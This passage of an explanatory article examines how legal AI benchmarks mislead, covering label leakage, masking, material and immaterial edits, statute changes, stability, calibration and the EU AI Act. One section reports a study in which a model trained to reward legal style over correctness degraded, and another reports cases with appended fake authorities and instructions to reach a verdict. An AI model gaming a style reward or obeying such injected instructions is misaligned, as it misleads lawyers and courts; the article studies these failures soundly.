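The scan can also miss a label because of translation. For type of procedure in the Netherlands, the permitted answers are English terms such as "appeal", but the decisions are in Dutch. The scan did no better than always choosing the most common answer (17%), while the models scored 82% to 97%. The models may have inferred the procedure from the text or translated a heading. Rechtspraak also stores the procedure as metadata, so the scan is worth repeating with the registry's own Dutch terms.

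### Why leakage makes models look equally good

When the heading contains the answer, every model that can find it gets nearly full marks, so the benchmark can't separate good models from bad ones. Masking the names widened the gap between the best and worst models on all six tasks. On the Dutch task, the gap grew from 0.6 points to 47.6.

Masking can also change which model comes first. On Lithuanian case type, Mistral Large 3 led Claude Sonnet 5 by 98.6% to 94.8% with the names intact, but Sonnet 5 led by 95.7% to 88.6% when they were masked. Only two of the 12 original tasks had a model that significantly beat all the others, and it was a different model each time. Two of the six masked tasks had such a model, and both times it was Sonnet 5. So even when no model appears to be best overall on a benchmark, one may still be better on documents without helpful headings.

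The original scores are misleading only if taken as evidence of legal understanding. For an archivist who wants to sort decisions by court, reading the court's name is the right method, and Mistral Large 3 would have been a good choice for the Lithuanian registry as it stands. A keyword search may do the same job at almost no cost.

### Scoring errors and a commercial connection

Ovcharov corrected the benchmark more than once after releasing it. His first scoring program accepted an answer if the correct label appeared anywhere in it, so it treated the Polish labels for "judgment" and "judgment with written reasons" as the same answer. The seven models it covered scored 97.7% to 100%, when their true accuracies were 67.1% to 73.8%.

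A later correction, by contrast, raised accuracy on Czech judgment form by as much as 90 points. The program had expected Czech answers without accents, so a model that correctly wrote "nález" instead of "nalez" got no credit. The program still reads only the first line of an answer, and 56% of Claude Haiku 4.5's Czech answers ran to more than one line, so its 57.8% accuracy on this task may partly reflect how it formatted its replies.

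In the Ukrainian paper, Ovcharov lists his affiliation as SecondLayer. The company is based in Kyiv and sells subscriptions to a platform for legal research and analysis of court decisions, according to its Stanford CodeX directory entry, *SecondLayer / LEX AI*. He therefore has a commercial interest in how people judge such tools. But the audit weakened his earlier results, none of the nine models is his company's, and he released the data, predictions and scoring code, so anyone can check the figures.

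### What a masked score can measure

Masking removes the label's name but leaves other cues to it. All the Dutch advice comes from the procurator general's office, which supplies exactly half of the documents in that task, so any mention of the office as the author identifies the label. The standard European case number also contains a code for the court. In the guide's example, ECLI:NL:HR:2012:1312, "HR" stands for the Hoge Raad, the Dutch Supreme Court. A model could predict the label from such codes, or from the layout, without using the argument.

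A masked score is therefore best read as an upper limit on what a task measures beyond looking up the label's name. For French court type that limit is as high as 99.9%, but most of it could come from the "pourvoi" number and similar details. The limit also includes lucky guesses, so Qwen3's 52.3% on the Dutch task is evidence of almost nothing beyond guessing. Masking can also confuse a model and lower its score, so the score doesn't limit what the model could do with ordinary text.

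Even a task without these cues might not require legal reasoning. Identifying the court that wrote a decision, or the decision's form, takes some knowledge of procedure but no judgment about which side has the better case. Multi-Legal-Bench comes closest to testing that judgment with French outcomes, where models receive the facts without the ruling and choose among seven results. The scan gains nothing on this task, and the nine models score between 27% and 44%. Three score below the 32% they would get by always answering "granted".

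Those low scores don't show that the models reason badly either. About 93% of the decisions come from the Cour de cassation, which reviews only whether the lower court applied the law correctly, and half of the fact sections have 825 characters or fewer. A French lawyer would want to read the grounds of appeal before predicting the result.

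## Changing a material fact or rule to see whether the prediction follows

Masking a name or deleting a heading tests whether a model can predict the outcome without that cue, but not whether its prediction depends on the law. Testing for legal reasoning requires both material edits, which change a fact or rule that should affect the outcome, and immaterial edits, which change something that shouldn't.

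### Two rates over edited cases

Each kind of edit has its own rate:

Stability rate = immaterial edits after which the prediction stays the same / all immaterial edits

Correct-change rate = material edits after which the prediction changes to the new correct answer / all material edits

Suppose a tribunal can hear a dismissal claim only if the worker files it within 90 days, with no exceptions. Ms Reed files a claim against Northgate Foods on day 90, so the tribunal can hear it. Researchers make an immaterial edit by renaming the parties Mr Okafor and Dunmore Ltd, and a material edit by moving the filing to day 91. They also try both edits together.

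| | Original | New names | Day 91 | New names and day 91 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Hear | Hear | Reject | Reject |
| Model that never changes its answer | Hear | Hear | Hear | Hear |
| Model that goes by the employer's name | Hear | Reject | Hear | Reject |
| Model that changes its answer after any edit | Hear | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| Model that compares the date with the limit | Hear | Hear | Reject | Reject |

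The model that never changes its answer has a perfect stability rate but a correct-change rate of zero, and the model that changes its answer after any edit has the opposite result. Only the model that compares the date with the limit does well on both. Each edit also needs its own version of the case, because the model that relies on the employer's name gets the case in the last column right without using the date.

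A stable prediction can also be wrong for both versions of a case. *InsClaimBench* (2026), which tests six models on insurance claims rather than court opinions, therefore counts a pair as correct only if the model gets both versions right. Even when models had originally answered part of a claim correctly, they got 29% to 40% of the required updates wrong.

Many tests measure only stability. *AFL-Law*, for example, checks whether prompted models give the same verdict on 100 Indian Supreme Court cases after changes in framing, language and irrelevant references to authority.

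### Models trained on Chinese criminal cases

In *LJPCHECK*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024) tried both kinds of edit on five models trained to predict the charge and prison term from the facts of a case. Lawformer, Dependent-T5 and Rformer are fine-tuned language models, while TOPJUDGE and NeurJudge are simpler neural networks.

The immaterial edits changed, added or removed details such as the defendant's name, gender, ethnicity and education, or the time and place of the crime. The material edits added or removed a fact that affects the sentence, such as the defendant's voluntary surrender or the victim's forgiveness. The researchers couldn't know exactly how much a material edit should change the sentence, so they checked only whether the predicted term moved in the right direction. In one failure, a model raised its predicted sentence for a driver from 12 to 20 months after the researchers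 added that he had called the police and surrendered.

The last two columns below average the results for prison terms over eight immaterial and five material tests.

| Model | Charge accuracy on ordinary cases | Passed immaterial edits | Passed material edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurJudge | 73% | 76% | 54% |
| TOPJUDGE | 76% | 93% | 43% |
| Lawformer | 77% | 82% | 38% |
| Rformer | 87% | 81% | 32% |
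| Dependent-T5 | 78% | 94% | 31% |

A model whose predicted sentences moved up or down at random would pass about half of the material tests, and four of the five models did worse than that. Dependent-T5 was the most stable model but also the least responsive to facts that should matter, so a stability rate alone isn't enough to judge a model. Rformer was about ten points more accurate than the next best model on ordinary cases but came second to last on the material tests.

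Zhang and colleagues observe that models that did better on the material edits did worse on the immaterial ones. They suggest that a model sensitive to sentencing facts may also be sensitive to everything else. NeurJudge and Dependent-T5 fit this pattern, but TOPJUDGE came second on both kinds of edit. With that exception and only five models, the evidence for a trade-off is weak.

A version of Rformer trained on nearly eight times as much data passed 85% of the immaterial edits, up from 81%, and 31% of the material ones, down from 32%. More data from the same source evidently made the model less sensitive to immaterial edits without making it respond better to sentencing facts.

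These results are mostly about sentencing, where judges have discretion and training labels are noisy. Predictions of the charge were more stable. Changing the name, for instance, altered the predicted charge in 1.7% to 9.7% of cases and the predicted prison term in 7.6% to 22.0%.

### A prompted model and misleading additions

In *Which Changes Matter?*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) try to measure how a prompted model, GPT-5.2, responds to immaterial and material edits to Chinese criminal cases. Their immaterial edits include changes to a defendant's gender or wealth, paraphrases, fake legal authorities and emotional language. Their material edits change an element of the offence, the defendant's mental state, or an exception such as self-defence. They also test whether a model can choose between similar offences, such as theft and fraud.

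The test of material edits used 8,000 pairs of short cases built from templates, and the model had to list every statute that applied to the edited case. The test of immaterial edits used real cases with misleading text appended, such as an invented authority or an instruction to reach a particular verdict.

| System, all using GPT-5.2 | All statutes right after a material edit | Same statutes after misleading text |
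|---|---|---|
| Plain instructions | 69% | 6% |
| Told to reason in steps | 71% | 4% |
| Given solved examples | 74% | 7% |
| LexGuard | 77% | 26% |

The first column measures whether the model's answer is right after the edit, regardless of its answer before, so it can overstate how often the model changes its answer correctly. For example, if an edit adds a surrender, the statute on surrender now applies, and a model that listed that statute in every case would be right without changing its answer. The study also reports a "change alignment" score of 74% for plain instructions, but it defines the score in two ways. The formula in the main text counts any change, even to another wrong answer, while the appendix describes an average score.

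The 6% figure is probably weak evidence of how models handle ordinary immaterial edits. The real cases involve about five statutes each, and the whole list has to stay the same, so a model could fail without being misled. Running GPT-5.2 twice on the unedited cases would show how often its list changes without any edit. Even LexGuard, the strongest system, had the full list right in only 5% to 11% of cases before the misleading text was added, so its success rates against each type of attack are based on two to four cases. The results also don't include a separate stability rate for gentler edits, such as a change of gender.

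The researchers' own system, LexGuard, uses one copy of GPT-5.2 to extract facts and propose statutes for the prosecution, and another to do the same for the defence. A solver, a program that checks logical conditions, then rejects any statute whose conditions the extracted facts don't meet. The solver's rules leave out attributes such as ethnicity, so these can affect the result only through the facts GPT-5.2 extracts.

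But extraction can go wrong, as it does in the paper's worked example. The judgment describes a man who sold two grams of methamphetamine. It mentions earlier administrative detentions and compulsory drug treatment, and records that the police arrested him and he confessed. GPT-5.2 instead extracted several earlier convictions and a voluntary surrender. The solver then confirmed that the statutes on repeat offenders and surrender applied, which followed logically from the extracted facts, but those facts weren't in the judgment.

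### Changing the statute

Researchers can also change the law while keeping the facts the same. Sadhu and colleagues replaced the authority named in a question, but changing the rule in the statute is a more direct test.

*LawShift* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2025) divides criminal statutes into six parts: who acts, what they do, to whom or what, the objective conditions, the subjective conditions and the sentence. It applies 31 types of revision, such as widening the scope of an offence, adding a condition or raising a penalty. New statutes have no decided cases to supply labels, so the researchers worked out how each revision should affect a prediction. For example, if a revision adds a condition that the facts don't meet, the offence should no longer apply.

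Han and colleagues tested five models, including trained classifiers and large language models. The models were reliable when the prediction should stay the same and much weaker when it should change. The large language models adapted better only when the revision changed the sentence. All five models did better when a revision stated a change explicitly than when it implied the same change by rephrasing the provision. They take this as a sign that the models may match keywords. That is plausible, although an implied change is also harder for a person to spot.

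If a model's prediction stays the same when the statute changes, what that failure shows depends on whether the model was given the new text. A fine-tuned classifier that receives only the facts will apply the old law, however well it learned it, because nothing in its input reflects the change. The remedy is to retrain it or add the statute to its input. A prompted model that receives the new text and still applies the old rule has failed to follow the law it was given.

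*WuYu-EnvLE-Bench* (2026) applies this second design to Chinese environmental penalties. It presents the same facts once with the real rule and once with an altered one, so a model can't answer the altered version from memory.

Prompted models can also apply new law too readily. Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026), in *Asking For An Old Friend*, found both errors in answers about German statutes: models applied superseded provisions, and they preferred the newer version when the older one governed. Jung, Yoon and Cho (2026), in *CALRK-Bench*, tested the choice between old and new law directly with Korean cases. Each question describes a decided case and a later change in the law, and the model has to choose which dates for the act and the trial would lead to the same conclusion. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

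| Prompted model | Old rule governs | New rule governs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 62% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 5% | 60% |
| GPT-5, low reasoning | 43% | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | 20% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, low reasoning | 72% | 82% |

Llama's score of zero is too far below chance to come from guessing, which suggests that the model systematically picked dates on which the new rule applied. A test that used only cases under the new rule would have missed this and made the model look fairly good at following legal change. Even a little more reasoning greatly improved the results of GPT-5 and Gemini, and newer models may well do better still.

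Most legal benchmarks can't detect such errors. *NitiBench+* (2026) reviewed 53 of them and found that 44 cite statutes in their correct answers, but only nine record which version of the statute applies, and none grades a model on using the right version.

### Training models to use the facts that matter

Some researchers have tried to build the distinction between material and immaterial facts into training. Santosh and colleagues used adversarial training to remove suspected cues. In *Knowledge is Power*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) instead tried to identify the information that causes the judgment. They started from a fine-tuned LegalBERT and used European human rights cases and US contract clauses.

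They first ran software that extracts statements of who did what to whom, such as "Bob robbed Alice". They treated these statements as likely to contain the causal information and the rest of the text as mostly noise. One method, CIESAM, combined the original text with a condensed version made from the statements. The other, CASAM, changed the model's attention scores, which determine how much each word draws on every other word:

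S′ = αS + (1 − α)(S ⊙ A)

Here S holds the original scores, and A contains a 1 for each pair of words that the extracted statements connect and a 0 for every other pair. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying the two tables entry by entry. Connected pairs keep their original score, while the other scores shrink to a fraction α of their size. This weakens most of the unwanted connections but doesn't block them. A negative score gets more weight when it shrinks towards zero.

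The gains in macro-F1 were small:

| Task | LegalBERT | CIESAM | CASAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which articles the state violated | 66.0 | 67.4 | 68.5 |
| Which articles the applicant invoked | 75.2 | 76.7 | 76.0 |
| Type of contract clause | 81.9 | 83.6 | 83.5 |

(The text of the paper reports gains of up to 4.5 points, which its own table doesn't support.)

The stability results allow for an even smaller benefit. The researchers masked single words and punctuation marks and counted how often the prediction changed. In the task on violated articles, masking a word changed LegalBERT's prediction 0.34% of the time and CASAM's 0.25% of the time. The paper's text puts LegalBERT's rate at 14.40% or more, but the table has nothing close to that for this task. Masking one word in a long judgment is a very small edit, so a model that relies on a cue repeated throughout the judgment would easily pass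 this test.

Software that extracts statements doesn't separate the legally relevant ones from the rest. "Mr Lis represented the applicant" has the same grammatical form as "the officers beat the applicant". The method could therefore keep the stock sentence that helps a model recognise an inadmissible human rights case. The study didn't test material edits, so it gives no evidence that either method improved the correct-change rate.

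NeurJudge separates the facts relevant to sentencing from the rest. Zhang and colleagues suggest this may explain why it did best on their material edits. But its prison-term predictions were also the least stable, so the separation didn't stop irrelevant details from affecting them.

A newer approach creates examples in which only the material fact differs. *PROSE* (2026), which aims to correct a bias towards guilty verdicts, prompts a language model to turn a guilty case into an innocent one by changing a single element of the offence and keeping the rest as close to the original as possible. If the defendant committed the same act several times, the change must cover every occasion that could support a conviction, because otherwise the "innocent" version would still describe a crime.

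### Finding legal factors inside a model

Changing a fact or rule shows how a model's output responds, but a model could contain the relevant legal information without using it. Zhang and Ashley (2026), in *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, looked for such information in three small open models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They did not fine-tune the models or ask them to decide cases.

The researchers used 26 factors that legal experts had identified in US trade-secret disputes. One is that the company took security measures, which supports its case, and another is that outsiders could discover the secret by taking the product apart, which favours the defendant. Language models wrote short passages for each factor. The researchers then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from a model's internal activations whether a passage contained the factor.

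The best probe for every factor in every model reached an AUC of at least 0.998. AUC is the probability that a passage with the factor gets a higher score than one without it, and chance is 0.5. But a classifier that used only words and word pairs also came close to a perfect score, so the probes could have detected each factor's vocabulary rather than the legal idea.

Zhang and Ashley then broke the activations down into thousands of candidate features. A single well-chosen feature reached an average AUC of about 0.95, while five random ones reached 0.53 to 0.58. In the smallest model, one feature best indicated both that someone could reverse-engineer a product and that the defendant had done so. Descriptions of the two facts use much the same words, but the facts have different legal significance.

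Even a perfect probe wouldn't show that a model uses a factor to decide a case. Researchers train the probe separately from the model, and it can detect any information from the text that the model's activations retain. Suppose a classifier predicts the winner of a trade-secret case from the company's name. If the text describes locked cabinets and confidentiality agreements, a probe may well find "security measures" in the classifier's activations, even though those measures have no effect on the prediction.

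Zhang and Ashley suggest suppressing or amplifying a feature to see whether the output changes. That would be better evidence that the model uses the feature, especially if suppressing "security measures" moved the prediction towards the defendant and suppressing an unrelated feature didn't. Researchers would still need to check what the feature represents, because suppressing a feature for the word "confidential" might have the same effect.

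### Who decides which edits are material

Both rates depend on someone deciding in advance whether each edit should change the answer. Zhang and colleagues had two lawyers check their criminal test cases and a judge settle disagreements. The lawyers approved 89.5% and 91.3% of the cases, and their agreement was 0.71 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. That is good for legal annotation, but failure rates of a few per cent could still come from faulty edits.

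A detail can be material in one case but not in another. Zhang and colleagues treat the date of the crime as irrelevant, while in the Korean questions the date determines which law applies. Both choices can be right, because a date matters only if the law has changed or a deadline is involved. Even small edits can raise this problem. *Knowledge is Power* masks prepositions but leaves "of" and "for" alone because they can indicate ownership or purpose.

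An edit's type therefore doesn't reliably indicate its effect. In a breakdown of the material tests in *Which Changes Matter?*, 55% of the edits classed as "noise" changed which statutes applied, compared with 29% of those to the defendant's mental state or role. This may be because one edited case can combine several changes. In the printed example, the edit adds an intermediary, a corrupt purpose and a surrender. A model's response to such an edit doesn't show which change caused it.

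Language models also disagree about whether an edit changed a material fact. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) rewrote complaints in the voices of different people and had two models look for accidental changes to material facts. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 3.3% of the rewrites and GPT-5.2 flagged 11.7%, but only 1.8% were flagged by both. Excluding the flagged rewrites hardly affected the main result. GPT-4o-mini, a prompted model, made different decisions about money for two rewrites of the same complaint 5.0% of the time before the exclusion and 4.7% after. Part of that may be ordinary variation, since about 3% of its decisions changed when it received an identical text again.

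Jung and colleagues left out cases on which the law was controversial, and a law professor reviewed the rest. This makes the answer key more reliable but limits the results to fairly settled questions. It would be better to report cases where experts disagree about the correct answer after an edit separately than to count either answer as a failure, because a model that became less confident after such an edit might be responding sensibly.

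### Cues that come with the edits

An edit can also add a proxy cue. If every material edit inserts a sentence and every immaterial edit only swaps a name, a model that changes its prediction whenever text is added will score perfectly on both rates. A model may also pass the surrender test because it has learned that the word "surrendered" goes with shorter prison terms, in which case it would predict a shorter term even if someone other than the defendant had surrendered.

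Training on edited pairs carries a similar risk. In pairs like those in *PROSE*, a language model rewrites each innocent case but not the guilty one. A model trained on them might learn to associate rewritten prose with innocence. Rewriting the guilty cases too, without changing any material fact, would make that cue useless.

The best safeguard is an immaterial edit that closely resembles the material one. For trade secret cases, Zhang and Ashley propose passages in which someone other than the plaintiff took the security measures. In Ms Reed's case, researchers could leave her filing on day 90 and add that a colleague filed a separate claim on day 91. The text would contain the same late date as the material edit, but the tribunal could still hear her claim.

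## What a high score says about reliability in legal work

A benchmark score is an average over a particular set of cases. How well it predicts reliability in legal work depends on how closely those cases resemble the ones a court or law firm will give the model, including how often the same proxy cues appear in both.

### How the score depends on the cue

Suppose a model predicts which side will win, and its accuracy is 95% where a cue is present and 62% where it is absent. If p is the share of cases with the cue, then

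accuracy = 95p + 62(1 − p) = 62 + 33p.

| Cases | Share with the cue | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark test set | 70% | 66.5 + 18.6 = 85.1% |
| Real filings | 10% | 9.5 + 55.8 = 65.3% |

Both rows show the same model, and only the mix of cases differs. A second model that ignores the cue and is right 80% of the time, with or without it, would score lower than the first on the benchmark but almost 15 points higher on the filings. The second model is more accurate overall whenever fewer than about 55% of cases contain the cue.

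A reversed cue lowers accuracy more than a missing one. If there are only two possible outcomes and the cue now appears with the opposite outcome just as reliably, a model that still follows the cue will be right in only 5% of the filings that contain it. Its overall accuracy on the filings would fall to 56.3%.

This calculation assumes that the 95% and 62% carry over to real filings, which they may not. Test cases without the cue may be harder for some other reason, and real filings without it may be harder still. Measuring both figures again on a sample of the buyer's own cases would be safer. The sample has to be fairly large, since even 300 cases without the cue would leave a margin of error of about five or six points on the 62%.

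### What removes or reverses a cue

| Change | What happens to the cue |
|---|---|
| New parties | The names in the training data no longer appear. If a company that used to lose improves its procedures and starts to win, its name points the wrong way. |
| Anonymised files | Names disappear, and tags that the model may never have had in training replace them. |
| Drafts written before judgment | The court's phrasing, numbering and findings of fact don't exist yet. |
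| Another court | Headings and stock phrases differ, and a familiar phrase may go with a different result. |
| A changed statute | The usual phrases still appear, but the cases that contain them may now end differently. |

In the UK tribunal data, for example, the phrase "unauthorised deduction from" pointed to a win for the worker. If Parliament made such claims much harder to bring, workers would still use the phrase but would lose more often. A classifier trained on the old judgments would still treat the phrase as a sign of a win.

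Several of these changes often occur together. When a lawyer types in a new client's account, the text involves a new party and has no judgment or court formatting. The human rights classifiers became less accurate on later cases even though the court and the kind of document were the same.

### Where a stable proxy does little harm

Whether a model uses legal reasoning or proxy cues matters little to an archivist who wants to sort 400,000 old decisions by subject. The archive is complete, so a random sample from it contains each cue about as often as the rest does. The model's score on that sample is therefore a fair estimate of its accuracy on the whole archive, even if it relies on the court's letterhead rather than legal concepts.

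*Tasks and Roles in Legal AI* (Koenecke, Stiglitz and colleagues, 2025) similarly lists sorting cases by broad area of law, a simple labelling task, among the jobs where AI may perform well with a relatively low risk of error. It contrasts this with complex labelling, such as identifying which precedent controls a case, where mistakes are more consequential and harder to notice.

Scholars who use models to code past opinions can often accept proxies too, but they need to check which cases the model mislabels. Suppose companies and individuals each win half of their appeals, and a model has learned to associate company names with winning. It mislabels 10% of the companies' losses as wins and 10% of the individuals' wins as losses. Its accuracy is 95%, but its labels show companies winning 55% of their appeals and individuals 45%. A scholar who relied on them would report a ten-point advantage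 that doesn't exist. Checking a sample by hand, separately for each group, would reveal the problem.

Proxies can also be acceptable in a forecast. An insurer deciding how much money to set aside for 1,000 claims mainly needs the total to be about right, and it can update the model when the pattern changes.

### Where people are owed reasons

Besides a forecast, a worker deciding whether to sue needs to know which facts help her, what evidence is missing and whether the deadline has passed. A model that predicts a loss because workers in her industry usually lose can't provide this information.

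Koenecke and colleagues argue that legal AI should not generally deal directly with the public unless there is a robust way to verify its output, because people without legal training can't judge the answers. They see the most promise in tools for lawyers, who can judge them. But they also report a serious objection to this view, which is that low-income Americans don't get enough legal help for over 90% of their substantial civil legal problems. For many of these people, the alternative to an imperfect tool is no advice at all. That is a good argument for tools that explain deadlines and legal tests, but a much weaker one for tools that use proxies to predict who will win.

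The case against proxies is strongest when a tool helps a judge. A court owes two applicants with the same material facts the same treatment, even if one has a foreign name or no lawyer. It also owes the losing side reasons that it can challenge on appeal. High average accuracy satisfies neither requirement. A tool trained on past rulings can repeat an old bias, and if judges follow the tool, their new rulings may become training data for the next version.

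Leaving the final decision to a person reduces these risks but doesn't remove them, because recommendations affect decisions. Koenecke and colleagues describe a randomised trial of Praxis, a grid that uses a risk score and the type of charge to recommend how closely to supervise a defendant before trial. Officers trained to use it were 2.3 times as likely to recommend release, and judges released defendants in the Praxis group at their first appearance 1.9 times as often. Those defendants were also less likely to be rearrested or to miss court, so the results may well have been good. Praxis isn't a language model, but the trial suggests that a proxy in a recommendation could influence a court's decision.

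### Asking the same question twenty times

Equal treatment also requires a model to give the same answer to the same question. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) tested this on 500 US federal appeals cases in which the judges split two to one. OpenAI's o1 model summarised each case in five paragraphs, three on the facts and one on each side's best arguments, and changed the names of people and organisations. Other models then had to choose which party should win.

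The researchers gave each question to each model 20 times, using written instructions and no fine-tuning. They set the temperature, which controls randomness in word choice, to zero. They called a model unstable on a question if any of its 20 answers differed from the rest.

| Prompted model | Unstable questions | Agreed with the court |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
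| Gemini 1.5 | 50.4% | 46.4% |

These percentages count a 19–1 split the same as a 10–10 split, and for GPT-4o and Gemini a disproportionate number of the unstable questions had nearly unanimous answers. But 20 attempts can also miss rare changes. A model that gives the other answer 5% of the time would give the same answer all 20 times in more than a third of such tests.

A legal expert who reviewed pairs of contradictory answers found no unsound analysis in any of them. The models had weighed the arguments differently. In one free speech case, the result depended on whether a restriction went further than necessary, and the same model could argue either way. A lawyer who read only one of those answers would have little reason to suspect that the model's next answer might favour the other side.

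The accuracy figures probably don't show that any of the three models differs from chance. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme conclude that GPT-4o and Claude did slightly better than chance and Gemini did worse, with a margin of error of about one point. That margin is calculated as if 20 answers to one question were answers to 20 different questions. With only 500 separate cases, the true margin is probably about four points. A result near chance isn't damning here, because the judges disagreed on these cases too.

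All three models date from 2024, and the questions were deliberately difficult, so current models could be much more stable on routine questions. But stable answers can still rely on proxies. A fine-tuned classifier normally gives the same text the same label every time, and it would do so even if its rule were to always decide against State A. Repeating a question measures only random variation, so detecting a proxy requires changing the text.

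### When confidence matches accuracy

Many models give a confidence level with each prediction. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of its predictions made with 80% confidence are correct. The usual measure is expected calibration error, which sorts predictions into bands by confidence and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

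Here n_b is the number of predictions in band b, and n is the total. A score of 0 is perfect.

The model from the start of this section could have a calibration error of 0 while relying on its cue, as long as it was 95% confident where the cue was present and 62% confident elsewhere. It would also remain calibrated on filings where the cue was rare, and its low confidence would give a lawyer good reason not to trust it. But if the cue reversed in 10% of filings, the model would be 95% confident in predictions that were right only 5% of the time. Its calibration error would be 9 points overall and 90 points in the cases where the cue appeared.

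In *The Reliability Paradox*, Bihani and Rayz fine-tuned BERT and four related models on eight sets of non-legal texts, such as news stories, film reviews and tweets. They counted a prediction as a shortcut if any of the three words that contributed most to it was also strongly associated with the predicted label in the data. When the models sorted news by topic, 92% to 97% of predictions were shortcuts, yet the calibration error was only 0.01. On a task about hateful tweets, 92% to 95% were shortcuts, but the error was 0.36 to 0.48.

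Low calibration error can therefore go with heavy reliance on cue words. Bihani and Rayz conclude that better-calibrated models tend to rely more on shortcuts, but their results on that point are mixed. BERT fits the pattern when judging whether sentences are grammatical. However, on a task that sorts questions by type, it had the most shortcuts and by far the largest calibration error. Bihani and Rayz also define shortcuts broadly, since their definition can include "awesome" in a positive review.

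### Training a model to look like a lawyer

Polished legal prose can also make a model seem reliable. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) tested the effect of rewarding only this style in training. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, with reinforcement learning, in which a program scores a model's answers and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. Their program gave points for the number of citations, the amount of legalese and the length of the answer, but none for correctness. They then tested the model on 320 yes-or-no legal questions, with instructions to end each response with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No".

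| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all questions | 0.500 | 0.072 |
| Answers in the required format | 0.900 | 0.109 |
| Accuracy when the model answered | 0.556 | 0.657 |
| Average length in words | 107 | 193 |
| Average citations | 0.06 | 0.61 |

The fall in accuracy comes almost entirely from missing answers, which counted as wrong. Responses were limited to 256 tokens, but the reward for length kept rising up to about 308 words, more than would fit. Responses grew until they reached the limit, and because the answer was supposed to come last, many may have been cut off before it.

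The experiment therefore shows very little about legal reasoning. The model gave only about 35 usable answers after training, and the 95% confidence interval for their accuracy runs from 49% to 79%, so its accuracy may have risen, fallen or stayed the same. In a smaller test on 84 questions, it gave only five usable answers and got one right. It was barely better than chance before training, so it had little ability to lose. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge most of these limits, including that they trained only one model once. Running the trained model again with a higher token limit would show whether it had learned to avoid answering or had run out of tokens.

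In their check on citations, software found 12 case names in responses to the smaller test and checked their form. All 12 passed, but the check was very weak, because any two names of at least three letters joined by "v." would pass. One was "Bowers v. Hardy", which resembles the real case *Bowers v. Hardwick*. Some of the names may have been shortened versions of real ones, and only a search of a case database could settle which cases exist.

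### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they are intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a particular case. *Recital 61*, as reproduced by DATUREX, cites the danger of bias, errors and opacity. The category doesn't include a tool that a law firm uses to advise its own clients.

The main rule, in the European Commission's *Article 15*, requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. They must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. If a system continues to learn in use, its developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs affect its later inputs. Each system's instructions must state its accuracy and how the provider measured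 it.

The article sets no minimum score and doesn't mention proxy cues. What counts as "appropriate" depends on the system's purpose and the state of the art, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 74*. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions.

The European Commission's *Article 13* also requires providers to describe in the instructions known and foreseeable circumstances that could affect the expected accuracy, which may be more useful to buyers. A provider who knows that its model's accuracy drops from 95% to 62% without a certain cue should therefore have to disclose that, and reporting only the 85.1% average would be hard to defend. The duty helps less if the provider never looked for cues, although a drop on anonymised files or another court's documents is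 surely foreseeable.

These requirements don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) applies them to this group of systems from 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* page gives examples of how it would classify court tools. These examples come from guidelines that were still a draft in early September 2026, according to European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026).

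| What the tool does | Draft classification |
|---|---|
| Drafts a judgment or its reasoning | High-risk |
| Finds precedents from the facts and suggests how they apply | High-risk |
| Suggests text for repetitive cases from earlier outcomes | High-risk |
| Sorts new claims by type, such as contract or inheritance | Exempt |
| Sorts claims and also recommends whether they are admissible | High-risk, unless it makes only technical checks |
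| Anonymises decisions | Not high-risk |

Relying on proxies is acceptable in only some uses of these models. Admissibility is an especially relevant example, because the fine-tuned human rights models could recognise inadmissible cases from paragraph numbers and a stock sentence. A tool that recommended rejecting complaints on that basis might score well on past cases without basing its advice on any legal reason.

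### Results to ask for

A court or buyer should ask the provider for these results, measured where possible on a sample of its own files:

- accuracy with and without each suspected cue, and how often each cue appears in those files
- accuracy on documents written before the decision, from a later period and from any other court where the tool will be used
- the change in accuracy after masking names and headings, compared with masking equally common words that have nothing to do with the label
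- how often predictions change correctly after a material edit and stay the same after an immaterial one
- how often the answer changes when the same question is asked at least 20 times
- calibration error for each main group of cases, including any in which a familiar cue points the wrong way
- the share of questions with no usable answer, and the share of citations that a case database confirms both exist and support the point.
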